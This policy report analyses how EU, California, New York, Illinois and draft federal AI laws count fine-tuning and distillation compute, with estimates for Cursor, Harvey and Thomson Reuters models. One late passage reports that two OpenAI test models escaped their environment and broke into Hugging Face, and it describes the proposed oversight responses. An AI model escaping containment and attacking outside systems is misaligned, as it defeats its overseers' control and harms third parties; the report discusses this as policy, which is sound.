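In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed which companies the policy should cover among the choices facing California. The legislature may also change the law before anyone resolves that question. The governor has announced proposals for stricter oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), and Mowshowitz (*RTFB*, 2026) reports that a bill introduced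 in December would lower the threshold to 10^25.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from SB 53, but its final version has nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

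The original RAISE Act put its main duties on "large developers", meaning those that had spent more than $100 million on compute. The amendments replaced this with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

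A company that spends heavily on training but earns little could therefore move out of the top class, while one with large sales and a modest AI budget could move into it. The change affects a firm that fine-tunes only if that firm counts as a frontier developer. A typical fine-tuning firm would not have come close to the original test's threshold of $100 million in compute costs. Under the new test, whether a large retailer or bank that fine-tunes falls into the top class depends entirely on how the law counts the original developer's compute.

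The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clause on later fine-tuning and its definition of a frontier developer almost word for word, so it leaves the same question open. Unlike California, New York defines a "person" to include a group of people or companies "acting in concert", so two subsidiaries that split a training run would probably count as one developer, even under the own-compute reading.

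New York's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller firm that became a frontier developer by fine-tuning would have to publish a transparency report and report safety incidents, but it would not face the act's fines for failing to do so. The act exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules, which could allow it to clarify the definitions before a court does.

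### Distillation in the state laws

The original RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, which the National Law Review describes as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The amendments repealed and replaced the old provisions, and the new definitions do not mention distillation, although the article presents it as part of the amended law. SB 53's definitions do not mention distillation either.

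The omission greatly reduces the count. Suppose a firm trains a 70-billion-parameter student on 10 billion tokens generated by a frontier model. The training takes 4.2 × 10^21 operations, less than one twenty-thousandth of the threshold. Unlike fine-tuning, distillation need not start from the teacher's weights, so the student is hard to describe as a modification of the teacher, even under the cumulative reading. If the student starts from an existing model, that model's compute may count, but the teacher's probably does not.

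Curl warns that a developer could train a large teacher and then release a smaller student that has similar abilities but falls outside the law. Training the teacher with more than 10^26 operations would still make the company a frontier developer, and if its revenue was high enough, it would need a framework covering the teacher, including the teacher's internal use. But it could release the student without a transparency report. An outside firm that distilled the same teacher through an API would have no duties under these laws. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute, but firms would again need to know a figure that the teacher's developer may not publish.

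### Illinois and the three laws compared

Illinois' SB 315 became law in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) groups the law's main definitions with those of California and New York. SB 315 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies a revenue test only to large frontier developers. The comparison mentions no separate test for fine-tuning or distillation, so Illinois probably leaves the same question unsettled as the other two states.

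Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. As CSIS notes, California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, after their legislatures considered making such checks compulsory and dropped the idea. Being wrongly classed as a large frontier developer would therefore impose the greatest burden in Illinois.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
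|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Enacted in 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Minimum compute cost | None | None; the original $100 million test is gone | None reported |
| Revenue floor for frontier developers | None | None | None |
| Revenue floor for large frontier developers | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Yes, apparently similar |
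| Fine-tuning | Counts if "the developer" applies it to a preceding model | Same wording | No separate test reported |
| Distillation | Not in the definitions | In the original act, but not in the amended definitions | No separate rule reported |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audits | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $3 million for later violations |

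### The federal drafts of 2026

Congress has considered replacing parts of these laws with a national one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act* (2026) as a discussion draft in June. In July they introduced part of it as a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The Great American AI Act would use the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the Act's definition of a frontier model largely the same as the states', which suggests the Act would count fine-tuning in much the same way. However, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to qualify as a frontier developer. This would exempt small startups that fine-tune frontier models, however the compute test is read.

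The revenue floor unintentionally let a well-funded laboratory with no sales train a frontier model and have no duties, as the Canary Institute argued in its posts on the two proposals. In *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), the institute welcomes the FRONTIER Act's solution, which removes the floor for the basic duties. Any developer that trained a model past the compute threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours. But removing the floor also removes the protection for small firms that fine-tune, so it would matter to them again whose compute counts.

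The FRONTIER Act would count the original run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any other "substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This clause is the same as the states' except that "substantial" replaces "material". The bill's definition of a frontier developer omits the words "the person has used" and covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. This wording still fits the own-compute reading, but it makes it easier to argue that the threshold applies to the model's total compute rather than the compute the firm itself used.

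The word "substantial" creates a new problem because the bill elsewhere defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is *deployed* that requires a new risk assessment, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. Releasing weights takes no training, so the definition does not fit a clause that counts training compute. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could reduce the confusion.

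The FRONTIER Act would limit its heavier duties with a revenue and spending test that would solve most of the Airbnb problem. A large frontier developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A very large one would need more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and the Canary Institute expects about five companies to meet that test. Fine-tuning counts towards the spending thresholds, but ordinary corporate users spend far too little to reach them. The average of $7 million a year in a16z's surveys comes to $21 million over three years, about 2 per cent of the lower threshold, and part of that pays for running models rather than developing them.

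A spending test is easier to apply than Curl's "substantial AI development business", and it has a similar effect. But it would not help with the basic duties, which depend on compute alone. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so officials could exempt more firms over time but could not extend the law to smaller models. The Canary Institute wants the department to be able to lower the compute threshold but not raise it.

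Both proposals would override the main state laws, but in different ways. The Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate what happens after release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the act to affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois most, but warns that the line between development and use is hard to draw. For example, a state law on chatbots might require a company to fine-tune its model differently before release, and it is unclear whether that requirement would count as regulating development or use.

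The FRONTIER Act would override state rules only on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These subjects make up most of what the state laws require, and the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace, according to the Canary Institute's post. The override would have no end date. The bill also doesn't tie the override to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state rules might still be overridden, according to the post.

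Neither proposal is law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the full Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

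## Applying the rules to firms that fine-tune

Most firms that fine-tune stay far below the EU and US thresholds, however they count their compute. The doubtful cases are mainly companies that sell AI products, and at least one of these has used more compute on an open-weight model than its developer did.

### A startup that trains adapters

A startup that trains an adapter on an open model with 8 billion parameters, making three passes over 100 million tokens of its own text, uses 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. If the model's original developer pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens, the startup could do 25,000 times as much training before reaching a third of the original compute. If the startup could not find out or estimate the original compute, the EU's fallback threshold would apply, which is still about 3,500 times the compute it used.

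The state laws do not cover the startup either. Its own compute is about a ten-millionth of the 10^26-operation threshold. Even if it had to add the developer's compute, the total would be less than 1 per cent of that threshold. A smaller base model would lower the EU's one-third threshold, but a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does not normally count as general-purpose, so the EU rule would not apply.

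There is a small doubt about whether the startup becomes responsible for the model by selling it under its own brand. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), on general-purpose AI models, notes that the Commission's guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a modification below the one-third compute threshold. Orrick infers that the original developer is, unless the modifier sells the result under its own name or trademark, as many startups do. That exception comes from the EU's general guide to product rules and is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider "only if" its work significantly changes the model.

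If the original developer remains responsible, it needs to know what others have changed. Orrick suggests contracts that require modifiers to report their fine-tuning and submit to audits. This could work for a commercial model, but a startup that downloads open weights may never deal with the developer. A developer that restricts modification too tightly could also lose the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models.

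### An enterprise with hundreds of small jobs

A bank or retailer might run 300 fine-tuning jobs a year for different departments, products and batches of data. If each job trains a 70-billion-parameter model once on a billion tokens, as in the earlier example, the 300 jobs take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in total. It is not obvious, however, that the law should add them together.

If every job starts from the same downloaded model and produces a separate version, each version contains only one job's added training. The legal department's training did not change the marketing department's model, so there is little reason to count the two jobs' training together. The same is true if the firm discards last month's version and starts again from the original. But if each job continues from the previous version, the latest model includes the training from all 300 jobs.

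The guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications are added together, and Orrick advises firms to keep track of them in case they are. The wording suggests that they should be. The European Commission compares a modification with the "original model", which another company made, so a firm cannot easily treat its own previous version as a new starting point. If it could, it could avoid the rule by splitting a large training run into small ones. The coding company Cursor says on the product page for its own model, Composer, that it releases an improved version several times a day, trained on users' interactions. No single update of that kind would reach a threshold.

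Adding the jobs together matters for the enterprise in this example only if it cannot estimate the original compute. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a year of continuous updates adds 2 per cent to the original 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the enterprise would need almost 17 years to reach one third of that figure. Under the fallback threshold, it would become a provider after 80 jobs, or about three months.

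It is also unclear whether each version after that would count as a new model. The Commission treats a provider's later work as part of the same model, which would let the firm update its existing documentation. But it says different considerations apply when another company modifies the model, and does not explain how that company should treat its own later versions.

The 300 jobs together use about an eight-hundredth of the state laws' compute threshold, so adding them up makes no difference under those laws unless the base model itself took more than 10^26 operations. If it did, and the firm has to count the original developer's compute, the first job alone makes the firm a frontier developer. California might then require one transparency report from the firm or hundreds, depending on which of its changes count as substantial.

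### Product companies that train open models heavily

More companies have begun to release their own fine-tuned models. The research firm Forrester lists Harvey, Thomson Reuters, the insurer Travelers, the marketing software company Optimizely and the IT company Tech Mahindra. But it calls the pace "a relative trickle" across most enterprises. Cursor, Harvey and Thomson Reuters have disclosed enough for rough estimates.

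Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by Cursor's research team. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, updating all the weights.

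Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*), so Cursor added about three times the base model's compute. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same base, Cursor puts its own share at 85 per cent. This is 5.7 times the base model's compute, or 17 times the one-third threshold.

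Cursor does not say whether the 85 per cent refers to operations or chip time, and chips perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning. If it means chip time, the ratio falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at the midpoints of Epoch AI's efficiency ranges. If only the training step of reinforcement learning counts, and not the writing of answers, the ratio falls to 1.7. With that narrow count and the least favourable ends of Epoch AI's ranges, the ratio is about 0.5, still more than a third. These calculations treat all of Cursor's work as reinforcement learning, so they probably understate the ratio.

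The absolute amount is harder to estimate. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot pretrained K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. AgentWiki, an online reference site, lists 15 trillion tokens for K2.5 but does not specify whether these were in addition to K2's. Cursor's chart lists K2 and K2.5 as separate contributions, which suggests that they were. In that case, the base would have taken about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Composer 2.5 about 3.9 × 10^25 in total. If K2.5 was pretrained on only 15 trillion tokens, Composer 2.5's total would be about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

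Both totals exceed 10^25 FLOP, so if EU customers can use Composer 2.5, it probably makes Cursor a provider and also falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk. Cursor could argue that a coding model is too specialised to be general-purpose, but the Commission counts code as text, and Composer also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web.

Neither total reaches 10^26, so the state laws do not cover Composer 2.5 on either reading. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a larger successor that the company is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute, or roughly 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations. That would make its developer a frontier developer. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), so the revenue test would include SpaceX's sales. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the coding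 tool has since become Grok Build.

**Harvey.** Harvey intends Tenet to replace OpenAI's models in its legal software, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Harvey trained it from Moonshot's Kimi K3 with an adapter and reinforcement learning, using about 150 NVIDIA B300 chips for two months, or around 216,000 chip-hours. If B300s have about the same 16-bit speed as B200s and ran at 5 to 20 per cent of that speed, they performed between 9 × 10^22 and 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

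Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters and left the training details to a later technical report. Harvey does not need K3's exact training compute, because even if K3 took only as much as the much smaller K2, a third of that compute would be about 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the top of Tenet's range.

The answer could change under the fallback threshold or with a different method of estimation. Harvey reports more than 10,000 attempts at legal tasks in each pass over its training set, some of them using hundreds of thousands of tokens. If each attempt used 300,000 tokens, a pass would process 3 billion. Reinforcement learning with an adapter takes about eight operations per active parameter per token, so one pass would reach 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP only if half of K3's parameters were active at once, compared with 3 per cent in K2.5.

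The hardware estimate is therefore above the lower fallback threshold, while the token estimate for one pass is probably far below it. Additional passes could explain part of the gap, but Harvey does not give the number of passes. Chips may also have sat idle while the model searched files or waited for grades. Harvey would have to judge which estimate, if either, is within the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error.

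Harvey also trained separate models for reviewing documents, checking companies before mergers and searching a law firm's past work. These start from other base models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, so each needs its own comparison. Adding their compute to Tenet's would make no sense, since Harvey's software calls them as separate tools.

*Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes a model for law, tax and journalism that Thomson Reuters built by updating all the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The final run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The team never had more than 368 B200 chips, so the run took at most about 185,000 chip-hours. If it took all of those hours, with the chips running at 5 to 40 per cent of peak speed, it would have used 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

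Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it reported for the earlier Qwen3 models, the base model took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and training Thomson added at most 16 per cent. Even at the top of its range, Thomson's compute would exceed one third of the base model's only if Alibaba used fewer than about 18 trillion tokens, which is unlikely but possible. If Thomson Reuters could not estimate the base model's compute, even the low end of Thomson's range would exceed the ordinary fallback threshold.

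The whole project cost about $40 million, almost 90 times as much as the final run. Chen and colleagues include staff, experts, earlier experiments and infrastructure in that sum. Most of that does not count as training compute, so estimating compute from the total budget would be very misleading.

| Model | Base model | Compute the company added, in FLOP | Compared with one third of the original |
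|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | About 9 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 | About 9 times as much |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | About 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^25 | About 17 times as much |
| Tenet | Kimi K3 | About 9 × 10^22 to 3.5 × 10^23 | Very probably less |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | Qwen3.5-397B | At most 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.0 × 10^23, depending on chip efficiency | Probably less |

The ranges for Composer assume that Cursor's percentages refer to operations.

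Tenet and Thomson may still differ significantly from the models they were built on, which is the Commission's underlying concern. Harvey reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen legal tasks as K3. Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* reports that Tenet's scores on tests of legal knowledge hardly changed. Thomson's average score across a wide set of tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent, and its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3. The companies chose most of these tests themselves, but the gains suggest that a firm can change a model a good deal without coming near the one-third compute threshold.

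The state laws probably do not cover either model. If K3 has the same proportion of active parameters as K2.5, Moonshot would have needed about 190 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, almost six times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Reaching that threshold with Qwen3.5-397B would have taken nearly a quadrillion tokens.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A firm can also pay for a stronger model's answers and train a smaller model on them. In the example below, it buys a billion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters and trains the 8-billion-parameter model on them in a single pass.

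| Computation behind the result | FLOP | Does it count towards one third? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 4.8 × 10^19 | Yes |
| Generating the answers | 2 × 10^20 | Probably not |
| Pretraining the stronger model on 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | No |

The one-third test uses the Commission's narrower definition of training compute, which probably excludes the compute used to generate the answers. The firm often can't calculate that compute, because providers of closed models seldom publish their parameter counts. In this example, training and generation together come to about a thousandth of the one-third threshold, so including generation wouldn't change the result. The firm would exceed the threshold only if the stronger model's own training counted, and the Commission excludes it. The result under the state laws is probably the same.

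Synthetic data matters more when a company produces a lot of it. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some of these tasks, an AI agent deletes a feature from working software and the model in training has to rebuild it. Cursor also used earlier versions of Composer to set up training environments. Cursor doesn't say whether its 85 per cent includes any of this work. Composer 2.5 exceeds one third without it, but a company closer to that threshold would need to know which parts to count.

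Composer 2.5 also acted as its own teacher. When the model made a mistake, Cursor showed it the same situation with a hint, then trained it to give the improved answer without the hint. The Commission's exclusion for teacher models does not fit this case, because the teacher and student share the same weights.

Thomson is simpler to assess because Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation. They argue that distillation requires a stronger teacher, which the student usually cannot surpass.

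### When the base developer publishes no figure

The AI Act gives regulators better access to compute figures than it gives the firms that need them for the one-third test. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a developer must document its computing resources for the authorities. The information it must give to companies that build on its model covers the model's tasks, architecture, parameters and data, but not compute. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both requirements, although their models are among the easiest for others to fine-tune.

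*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a wider version of this problem. Firms that modify a model may know too little about it to identify the risks they have added, and the original developer cannot predict every modification.

A missing figure is rarely a serious problem for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The firm only has to show that the developer used more than three times as many tokens as it did, which is easy when the firm used millions and the developer used trillions. A firm that does heavy reinforcement learning needs a much better estimate.

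### Training through a hosted service

A customer of a fine-tuning service may not know the model's size or the number of chips it used. If the service charges by the token, the customer can still use the bill to work out an upper limit on the number of training tokens, which it can't do with an hourly price. A third of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run is 5 trillion tokens. At the $25 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1 in 2025, training on that many would have cost $125 million. A customer that paid $10,000 can be sure it used far fewer tokens.

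Large customers may get more detail. Harvey trained Tenet with Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for others, and could still report how many chips the training used and for how long. Cursor also used Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026). A provider can be a company that has a model developed for it, so Cursor and Harvey would be the companies to assess, even though Fireworks AI ran the training platform.

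Hosting companies may also hold the weights when customers use open models. NPR reports that many users of Chinese open models use them through paid hosts, partly to keep their data in the United States. A host that fine-tuned a model and offered it under its own name would itself be a modifier.

### Several firms modifying one model

A model can pass through several companies that each train it further. If three firms in turn each add 30 per cent of the compute in the model they receive, the final model has about 2.2 times the original compute. Each addition is below the one-third threshold relative to the model that firm received. But the additions equal 30, 39 and 51 per cent of the first developer's compute, so the second and third firms exceed the threshold if that is the baseline. The guidelines do not specify which model is the "original" in such a chain.

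These chains are likely to get longer. Harvey wants to help law firms build their own specialised models, which could put a law firm's training on top of Harvey's and Moonshot's. Each firm would need compute figures from the companies before it in the chain, and it may not know which companies those were. For example, eWeek reports that Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi.

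Joint projects raise a similar problem. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London run a research lab that made Snowdon, another version of Qwen3.5-397B with different values. The Commission usually treats the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, but it decides case by case.

### How the laws apply to each firm

The EU column assumes that the firm puts its model on the EU market. SB 1047 would have covered none of these firms. Composer 2.5 may have passed the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but its base model was well below 10^26.

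| Firm | EU provider duties | California, New York and Illinois | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup training adapters on a small open model | Not covered | Not covered | Thousands of times below every threshold |
| Enterprise making hundreds of separate small versions | Not covered | Not covered | Each version contains little added training |
| Enterprise updating one model hundreds of times, original compute unknown | Unclear | Not covered | The jobs may add up to more than the EU's fallback threshold |
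| Enterprise running small jobs on a base model above 10^26 | Not covered | Unclear | The state laws may count the original developer's compute |
| Cursor, with Composer 2.5 | Covered | Not covered | It added more compute than the base model took, but the total is below 10^26 |
| Harvey, with Tenet | Not covered | Not covered | It added well under a third of any plausible figure for Kimi K3 |
| Thomson Reuters, with Thomson-1.0-Large | Unclear | Not covered | The result depends on how many tokens Alibaba used |
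| Firm training a small model on a stronger model's outputs | Not covered | Not covered | The stronger model's training does not count |
| Firm late in a chain of large modifications | Unclear | Unclear | The rules do not settle which earlier compute counts |

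## Proposals for covering firms that fine-tune

A compute threshold can mislead because a cheap fine-tune can change a model's capabilities or weaken its safeguards. It can also miss leading models that took less compute than legislators expected. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 does not count models below that threshold as frontier models, so Anthropic does not have to publish transparency reports on them. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold.

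### Counting fine-tuning above 15 per cent

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the law count fine-tuning compute only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They rounded this figure up from 14.4 per cent, their rough estimate of the smallest increase in compute that detectably improves a model. They were writing about President Biden's executive order, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

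Suppose a developer had a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and wanted a better one. Training a new model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have triggered the order's reporting duties. The developer could instead have added 4 × 10^25 to the old model, for the same total, and argued that only the first 8 × 10^25 counted. Under the 15 per cent rule, the addition would count because it is half the original compute.

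The case for ignoring smaller jobs is that most fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing abilities and adds little general ability. The rule would also spare firms from recording every small job. The resulting error would be modest, since a model just under 10^26 could reach at most 1.15 × 10^26 without its fine-tuning counting, and the European Commission accepts errors twice as large in companies' estimates. But the law would have to compare the total of all later training with the original model. If it compared each job only with the previous version, a developer could nearly double the compute with five jobs of 14 per cent each, none of which would count.

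SB 53 has since closed the loophole more fully by counting all the fine-tuning a developer applies to its own model. Adding the 15 per cent rule now would weaken the law. For example, a developer that pretrains with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and adds 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier developer today, but would not be under the rule, because the addition is only 10.5 per cent of the original compute.

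For firms that modify other companies' models, the 15 per cent threshold is lower than the EU's one-third threshold, but crossing it would have a smaller effect. It would only add the firm's training to the total, which would still have to pass 10^26. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is far beyond 15 per cent and Thomson Reuters' model may be slightly beyond it, but neither total reaches half of 10^26. The work that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 would not have counted at all, because it took only 5.5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining.

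Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a different correction for distillation and similar methods, in which one model helps to train another. Regulators would assume that these methods cut the computation needed by up to about tenfold, so a student model that took 2 × 10^25 operations could count as 2 × 10^26. A student with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, would count as 4.2 × 10^22 at most and remain far below the threshold. For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, they estimate a saving of 20 to 76 per cent, which would multiply the count by between 1.25 and about 4.2. That range is wide enough that a developer near the threshold could argue for whichever result it preferred.

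### Duties on the original developer, the modifier or neither

Legislators could also start by deciding which company should manage the risk. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford examine three options, mainly for the EU and the UK.

One proposal is to make the original developer responsible for what others may do with its model. A law could require the developer to adopt certain safeguards and restrict some kinds of modification. Few companies build foundation models, so the regulator would have few firms to supervise, and those firms generally have the money and expertise to comply. This option suits closed models, whose developers run the fine-tuning themselves and can refuse a request.

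This approach works less well for open weights, because the developer loses control of a copy once somebody downloads it. If the developer's safeguards fail, the regulator may have no power over the firm that made the change. A developer that fears liability may also forbid too much, as startups warned during the debate on SB 1047. American and European regulators also face a practical problem, because Cursor, Harvey and Thomson Reuters all started from open models made in China, and a US state would struggle to supervise their developers.

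Another option is to regulate modifiers directly. They know what they have changed and who will use the result, and a regulator could act against them without going through the original developer. They might have to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities, or report risks and incidents. Williams and colleagues would use criteria to limit these duties to some modifiers, ideally those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

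Regulating everyone who modifies a model is difficult because there are so many of them, from individuals to large corporations, all over the world. If each of the 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face had needed one round of expert review at $5,000, as in the earlier example of a firm testing its own model, the total would have been $400 million, most of it spent on harmless versions.

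Governments could instead rely on liability and voluntary guidance, without adding new duties. Modifiers already have to obey other laws. In the EU, these include data protection law, which applies to personal data in a fine-tuning set, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for digital products. Courts or legislators could clarify when a modifier must pay for harm its model causes. That would keep regulation narrow, but Williams and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. Liability takes effect after the harm, and a startup could not pay for a disaster on the scale that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

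They recommend starting with guidance for both original developers and modifiers. Any law on original developers should include some duties concerning later modification, and governments should watch how modifiers develop and be ready to add targeted duties. These duties need not depend on compute. A 2025 British bill, for example, targeted the purpose of the modification by including an offence for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

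This order of priorities fits what is known about fine-tuning firms, most of which make small changes for ordinary commercial reasons. But it postpones deciding which modifiers should have duties of their own, which is the hardest question. The remaining proposals offer a numerical threshold or a test for deciding this.

### California's review and the move towards 10^25

California began to revise SB 53 after an incident in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company did so voluntarily (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state held that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI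 hacks*).

That threshold is based on harm rather than compute. SB 53 treats loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This incident compromised computer systems, so counting smaller models as frontier models would have made no difference. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information.

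*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom of California ordered state agencies in September to prepare recommendations on independent verification, auditors placed inside AI companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. The governor published the resulting review on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during training and deployment, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

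The governor's announcement says the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that phrase would include every startup that sells a fine-tuned model. The main bill that followed, AB 1, is narrower. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December, and Mowshowitz reports that it would lower the compute threshold for a frontier model to 10^25.

*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets out the rest of AB 1. Some duties would apply to every frontier developer, but the strongest would apply only to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Those companies would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state. The bill would expand incident reporting to include loss of control like that seen that summer, with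 a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Her office calls it "unclear" whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable under existing law, while the state was more definite.

Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, at the same time. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model to speed up that research. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, and Mowshowitz believes SB 13 would build on AB 1. California's Department of Justice co-sponsors AB 1 and SB 27.

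Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January to carry out the review's recommendations, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California bills normally take effect the following January unless they pass with a two-thirds vote as urgent measures. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of the proposed requirements on testing and controlling AI development.

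### The argument over 10^25

The idea of a lower American threshold began outside California. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress by October 2026, that also classed models above 10^25 as frontier models. The argument for lowering the threshold is that developers now need less compute to reach a given level of ability. McCandlish's statement supports this argument, because it means the existing threshold misses most recent releases from one leading laboratory. A threshold of 10^25 would also match the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

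David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied that Anthropic's draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. At the end of November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small developers can, so the rule could protect the companies it was meant to restrain.

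Sacks's comparison applies only to the very largest models. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold and may even have fallen below it. His warning about cost also depends on which duties the threshold triggers. AB 1 would reserve its most expensive requirements for companies with research budgets over $100 million. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects critics to call it a favour to the leading laboratories, but says the companies it would disadvantage are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

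The word "eventually" is the strongest part of Sacks's objection. A training run of 10^25 operations would have cost about $46 million in H100 time at the composite prices of late 2023, and about $20 million at those of March 2026. If the price keeps falling, many more startups will be able to afford such a run, though a startup that can spend $20 million on one run can presumably also afford to report on it.

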